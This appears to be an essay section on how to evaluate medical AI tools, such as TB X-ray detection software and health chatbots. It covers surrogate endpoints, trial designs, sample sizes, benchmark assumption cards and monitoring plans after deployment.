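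According to *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints*, researchers validating a surrogate must show that patients who do better on it also tend to do better on the outcome that matters, and that treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve that outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually meet the first requirement but less often the second. A surrogate can fail the second if, for instance, the treatment affects survival by another route or the patient's general health influences both the surrogate and survival.

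An older approach, Prentice's criteria, asks whether the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that a surrogate can pass this check without a causal link, because the method ignores common causes. The more convincing check uses many randomised trials and asks how well the effect on the surrogate in each one predicts the effect on the outcome:

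$$\text{effect on outcome} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{effect on surrogate} + \text{error}$$

For a good surrogate, the error is small and $\alpha$ is close to zero, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the outcome either.

There are too few suitable TB trials to show whether a larger gain in accuracy leads to a larger fall in deaths. Only two randomised trials of CAD have reported patient outcomes, and nearly all the Xpert studies compared the same two tests. Evidence from medicine as a whole is discouraging. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic prediction rules* cites an analysis of many randomised trials of tests, in which effects on care did not correlate with effects on patients' health. But that analysis combined very different diseases, which could hide a strong link for TB, since drugs usually cure it. Counting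 treatment starts as evidence of benefit still seems reasonable for TB, as long as the patients treated have the disease.

A correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness across AI models is weaker evidence than either of the correlations above. Suppose five health chatbots score between 50% and 90% on a medical exam, and users choose the right action five percentage points more often for every ten points higher a chatbot scores. The companies with the best models may also have built the best interfaces, which ask users about symptoms they haven't mentioned. If one company raises its exam score by ten points by training on exam questions, the correlation predicts a gain of five points for users. The real gain could be zero, because the interface hasn't changed.

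Better evidence would come from a series of randomised trials, each comparing two versions of an assistant. If larger differences in score regularly came with larger differences in what users achieved, developers could rely on the score to judge the next version, at least for similar users and tasks.

### What each study design can establish

| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
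|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: software works beside current practice and staff don't see its results | Google's software in Lusaka | Accuracy with local patients and equipment | Whether staff would act on the results |
| Within-person comparison: everyone gets both strategies | TB TRIAGE+ | Which strategy finds more cases | What would happen with neither |
| Individual randomisation | PROSPECT | Effect on treatment or health | Effects on a whole clinic or community |
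| Cluster randomisation: whole clinics or districts | XPEL-TB | Effect of a new way of working | Small effects, unless there are many clusters |
| Staggered rollout in random order | LuAna | Effect while everyone eventually gets the tool | Long-term effects, once nobody is waiting |
| Monitoring after release | Checks on low-scoring X-rays | Changes in performance, and some rare harms | Cause, unless a comparison group remains |

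Silent running costs little and puts no patient at risk, so it makes sense for nearly any tool. Researchers can next ask doctors what they plan to do, show them the result, and ask again. In an American registry of PET scans, a type of scan used for cancer, results changed doctors' decisions on whether to treat in more than a third of patients. This design can exaggerate how much a test changes care because, as Staub and colleagues warn, doctors may think less carefully about the first plan when they know they can revise it.

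Randomised trials of tests have to be large because, as Bossuyt explains, only people whose results would differ between the two tests can get different care. In a drug trial, everyone in one group gets the drug. Suppose treating the people whose results differ cuts their risk of death from 20% to 10%. A trial of the treatment in those people alone would need about 200 per group. If they make up 5% of everyone tested, and 5% of everyone tested dies, a trial of the tests would need about 28,000 people per group.

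Researchers can avoid much of this by giving everyone both tests and randomising only the people whose results disagree, a design discussed in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*. In the example, they would test about 8,000 people to find the 400 they need. Randomising them is ethical only if doctors don't know whether treating them would help. It would be wrong to withhold a sputum test from someone with a high CAD score and a bad cough, but it might be acceptable to randomise people with no symptoms and a "trace" Xpert result to immediate treatment or close follow-up.

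Randomising whole clinics suits tools that change how everyone there works, but it requires more patients because those at the same clinic resemble one another. If $m$ is the number of patients per clinic and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, the trial needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. With 20 clinics, 200 patients in each and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, 4,000 patients provide as much information as about 1,340 randomised individually.

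A staggered rollout in random order largely answers the strongest objection to trials, which is that delay leads to deaths where there is no one to read X-rays. Few programmes can equip every district at once, so some districts will have to wait anyway. Drawing lots for the order adds no delay overall, and the ministry can still serve the worst-affected districts first by drawing lots within groups of similar need. Analysts then have to compare districts with and without the tool in the same month, because TB rates may be falling everywhere.

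The objection to delay is harder to answer if a programme could equip everyone immediately. Even then, delay causes deaths only if the tool works and the money would do less good elsewhere. In PROSPECT, giving everyone with a cough an Xpert test and no X-ray would probably have cost less than CAD, so a clinic with enough Xpert machines might save more lives by testing this way.

Rare harms require monitoring after deployment, because ruling them out beforehand would take far more tests than any ordinary trial includes. If an AI assistant causes a serious injury once in 50,000 uses, a service with 100,000 uses a day would cause two a day. If one injury in 20 led to a report, the developer would hear of one about every ten days.

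That works only for harms that people recognise. If a chatbot tells someone with early meningitis to rest, the death may look like any other death from meningitis. A service can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old system after release, so that analysts can see whether bad outcomes are more common with the new one. Monitoring is not enough for harms so severe that one case is too many, such as help with a biological weapon, so safeguards against these have to work before release.

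### Writing down what a score assumes

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) proposes that developers publish a "BenchmarkCard" with every health benchmark. The card would state who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the relevant facts, whether each is a single message, whose decision counts as the correct answer, and what outcome the benchmark measures. A hospital would then mark which of these assumptions also hold for its own patients.

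The card separates task assumptions from outcome assumptions. Evaluators can test a task assumption, such as that patients describe their symptoms fully, by collecting real conversations. To test an outcome assumption, such as that patients follow the advice, they need data on what people do after the conversation.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the difference with Bean and colleagues' chatbot study.

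| Setting | Relevant condition named | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Complete case written by doctors | 95% | – |
| Single message written by a patient | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 points |
| Patient's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

They attribute the first 31 points to task assumptions and the last 30 to outcome assumptions, and conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap. The gap would narrow because the benchmark score would fall to 64%, nearer to what users achieve, but the users would do no better. The last 30 points also don't depend only on how people behave, since a chatbot that listed fewer wrong conditions might make the right one easier to pick out.

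Raman and colleagues answer the objection that all this is too burdensome by saying that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples of real use. That is realistic for large effects, because about 100 messages of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 83%. Their exemption for coding, where they say tests represent real use, is less convincing given METR's trials with developers and the broken tasks in SWE-bench. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards help.

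The same division applies to CAD. Silent running can test the task assumption that local X-rays resemble those in the accuracy study. The assumption that flagged people get treatment they would otherwise have missed is an outcome assumption.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a similar document for regulators, which they call a Validity Case. An institution would have to state exactly what it claims to know from the system's output, give the evidence, and name the people and setting to which the evidence applies. A regulator could then respond in four ways:

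- If the claim has no clear meaning, the institution rewords or withdraws it.
- If the evidence is too weak, the institution gathers more, narrows the use or waits.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the regulator allows only that use, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends the use and reconsiders past decisions.

Even a successful trial may support only a narrow claim. If a trial shows that doctors save time when a language model summarises patients' records, the summaries could still be unsafe, for example if the model turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy". Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. Similarly, a trial in which doctors correct the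 software's mistakes provides little evidence about using the software without doctors.

A trial result from one place may not carry over to another. The best way to handle this is to work out which parts of the result should carry over and measure the rest locally. Suppose usual care in the trial clinic treats 30 of every 100 people with TB, and CAD raises this to 80. In a clinic that already treats 60, the same CAD service would also reach 80, adding 20 people rather than 50. The second clinic can estimate this without its own trial by surveying how many cases it currently misses. The estimate assumes that its staff would follow up positive results as well as the trial clinic's staff did, which it can check during the first months of use.

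A Validity Case would also list the changes that require a fresh assessment, such as a new model, patient group or way of working, and name someone with the power to suspend use. Mukundan and colleagues add that limits on use must appear in the software itself and in staff procedures. This is sound advice, because many CAD users don't know they can change the threshold. But the Validity Case is still only a proposal, and institutions could easily treat it as paperwork. As the proposal acknowledges, a completed template assures nothing unless competent, independent reviewers examine the evidence behind it.

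### Trials of systems that keep changing

Guidance written for drug trials assumes that the treatment stays the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to AI in 33 guidelines. The paper advises researchers to keep the same model version throughout a trial, check whether the comparison group is secretly using AI, and randomise whole teams or classes where people would share what they learn. It also advises them to describe the result as evidence about one configuration, with particular users and tasks, rather than about AI in general.

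The guidance also sets the threshold for statistical significance at a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect at this threshold. ACT3's reduction in TB would meet it, but the increase in treatment in PROSPECT and the fall in deaths with AI-read electrocardiograms in Taiwan would not. The stricter threshold guards against hasty claims of benefit, but applying it to harms would be a mistake, because more real harms would be treated as unproven.

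Many uplift studies are too small even for the usual standard of 80% power. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people per group and a 50% success rate in the comparison group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate to about 75%.

Trials can be quick, which partly answers the common objection that AI models change within months, so a trial's result is out of date before anyone can use it. The larger Penda trial took only about four months, and much of the delay came afterwards, before its results appeared. Some findings also still apply after the model is replaced. For example, a newer model won't by itself make clinical officers act on warnings they tend to ignore.

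Researchers can also let the model change during the trial. They randomise people to the service, in whatever version is current, and record which version each person used. Buyers can use the result to decide whether to adopt a service that its developer will keep updating, which is the decision most of them face. But the result averages over several versions, so good updates could mask a harmful one. Each update should therefore pass a fixed set of tests before it enters the trial, and analysts should also examine each version's results separately, though these will be less precise.

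### A plan for a CAD programme

Suppose a country has 60 rural districts without a radiologist and can equip 20 of them a year with a van, an X-ray machine and CAD software. About 0.5% of adults have TB. The health ministry starts with a product that meets WHO's standards, since repeating the accuracy studies would waste money.

In the first two months, the teams X-ray 10,000 people and set a threshold that flags about 3,000. They give an Xpert test to everyone flagged and to 1,400 randomly chosen people below the threshold. Suppose the tests find TB in 45 of the flagged people and in none of the 1,400. The programme has then probably missed no more than about 15 cases below the threshold, so its sensitivity is probably at least 75%, not counting cases that Xpert misses. The 1,400 extra tests cost $21,000, at $15 each. That is a lot for a rough lower limit, but without them the ministry could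 not estimate sensitivity.

The ministry draws lots to decide which 20 districts go first. The main outcome is the number of people in each district who start TB treatment, wherever they were diagnosed and whether or not a laboratory confirmed the diagnosis. The ministry reports confirmed cases separately and follows a random sample of patients for six months to see who recovers.

If each van X-rays 20,000 people a year, it will reach about 100 people with TB. Using the later-step shares from the earlier screening example, about 63 of them will start treatment, including about 32 who would otherwise have missed it. Suppose a district normally treats 200 people a year. If the differences between districts that remain after allowing for their past numbers are about 15%, comparing 20 districts with the 40 still waiting gives about a 90% chance of detecting the extra 32. If those differences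 are 25%, the chance is only about 50%, and the ministry will also need the second year's data.

This design compares the whole package with no screening, which is the choice the ministry faces. It doesn't show whether the software is better than a radiologist. Before the results arrive, the ministry should decide how small a gain would lead it to spend the third year's money on something else, such as more Xpert machines for clinics.

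Once the vans are running, staff keep testing a small random sample of people with low scores. They also track the share of people each machine flags, since a sudden change may mean a fault or a new kind of patient. Before any software update, they run the old and new versions on a stored set of X-rays with known Xpert results and reset the threshold if necessary.

### A plan for an AI assistant

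Suppose nurses on a national health line take 2,000 calls a day, and the ministry wants a language model to speak to callers first. About 5% of callers need same-day care, and 80% of those currently get it. The main danger is that the model reassures people who should go to hospital.

The ministry first tests the benchmark's assumptions by collecting a few hundred real opening messages and measuring how much less accurate the model is on them than on complete cases written by doctors. Next, it runs the assistant on recorded calls, and doctors review the cases in which the assistant's advice differs from the nurse's. This can reveal dangerous advice, but it overstates the assistant's performance because the nurse has already asked the right questions. A few hundred volunteers therefore also use the assistant themselves, while a nurse watches and can step in.

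If these results are good, the line assigns callers at random to the assistant or a nurse. At first it sends one caller in 20 to the assistant, then moves to equal groups if no serious problem appears. The main outcome is the share of people needing same-day care who get it. Doctors who don't know which group each caller was in judge this from later medical records. The trial needs about 1,000 people who need same-day care in each group, or 40,000 callers in total, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of five percentage points if there is really no difference. The line could enrol that many in 20 days at full speed, though follow-up and review would take longer.

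If the assistant passes, the line still sends a random 5% of callers straight to a nurse. Over a year, that group will include about 1,800 people who need same-day care, enough to detect a fall of about three points among everyone else. The group is too small to show a change in deaths, so whenever someone dies within a week of calling, doctors also read the conversation and judge whether the advice contributed.

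Each new model the developer releases first has to pass the tests on real messages and recorded calls. The line then uses it for one caller in 20, chosen at random, and the old version for the rest. A named doctor can switch every caller back to nurses at any time, so the ministry has to keep enough nurses to answer them.
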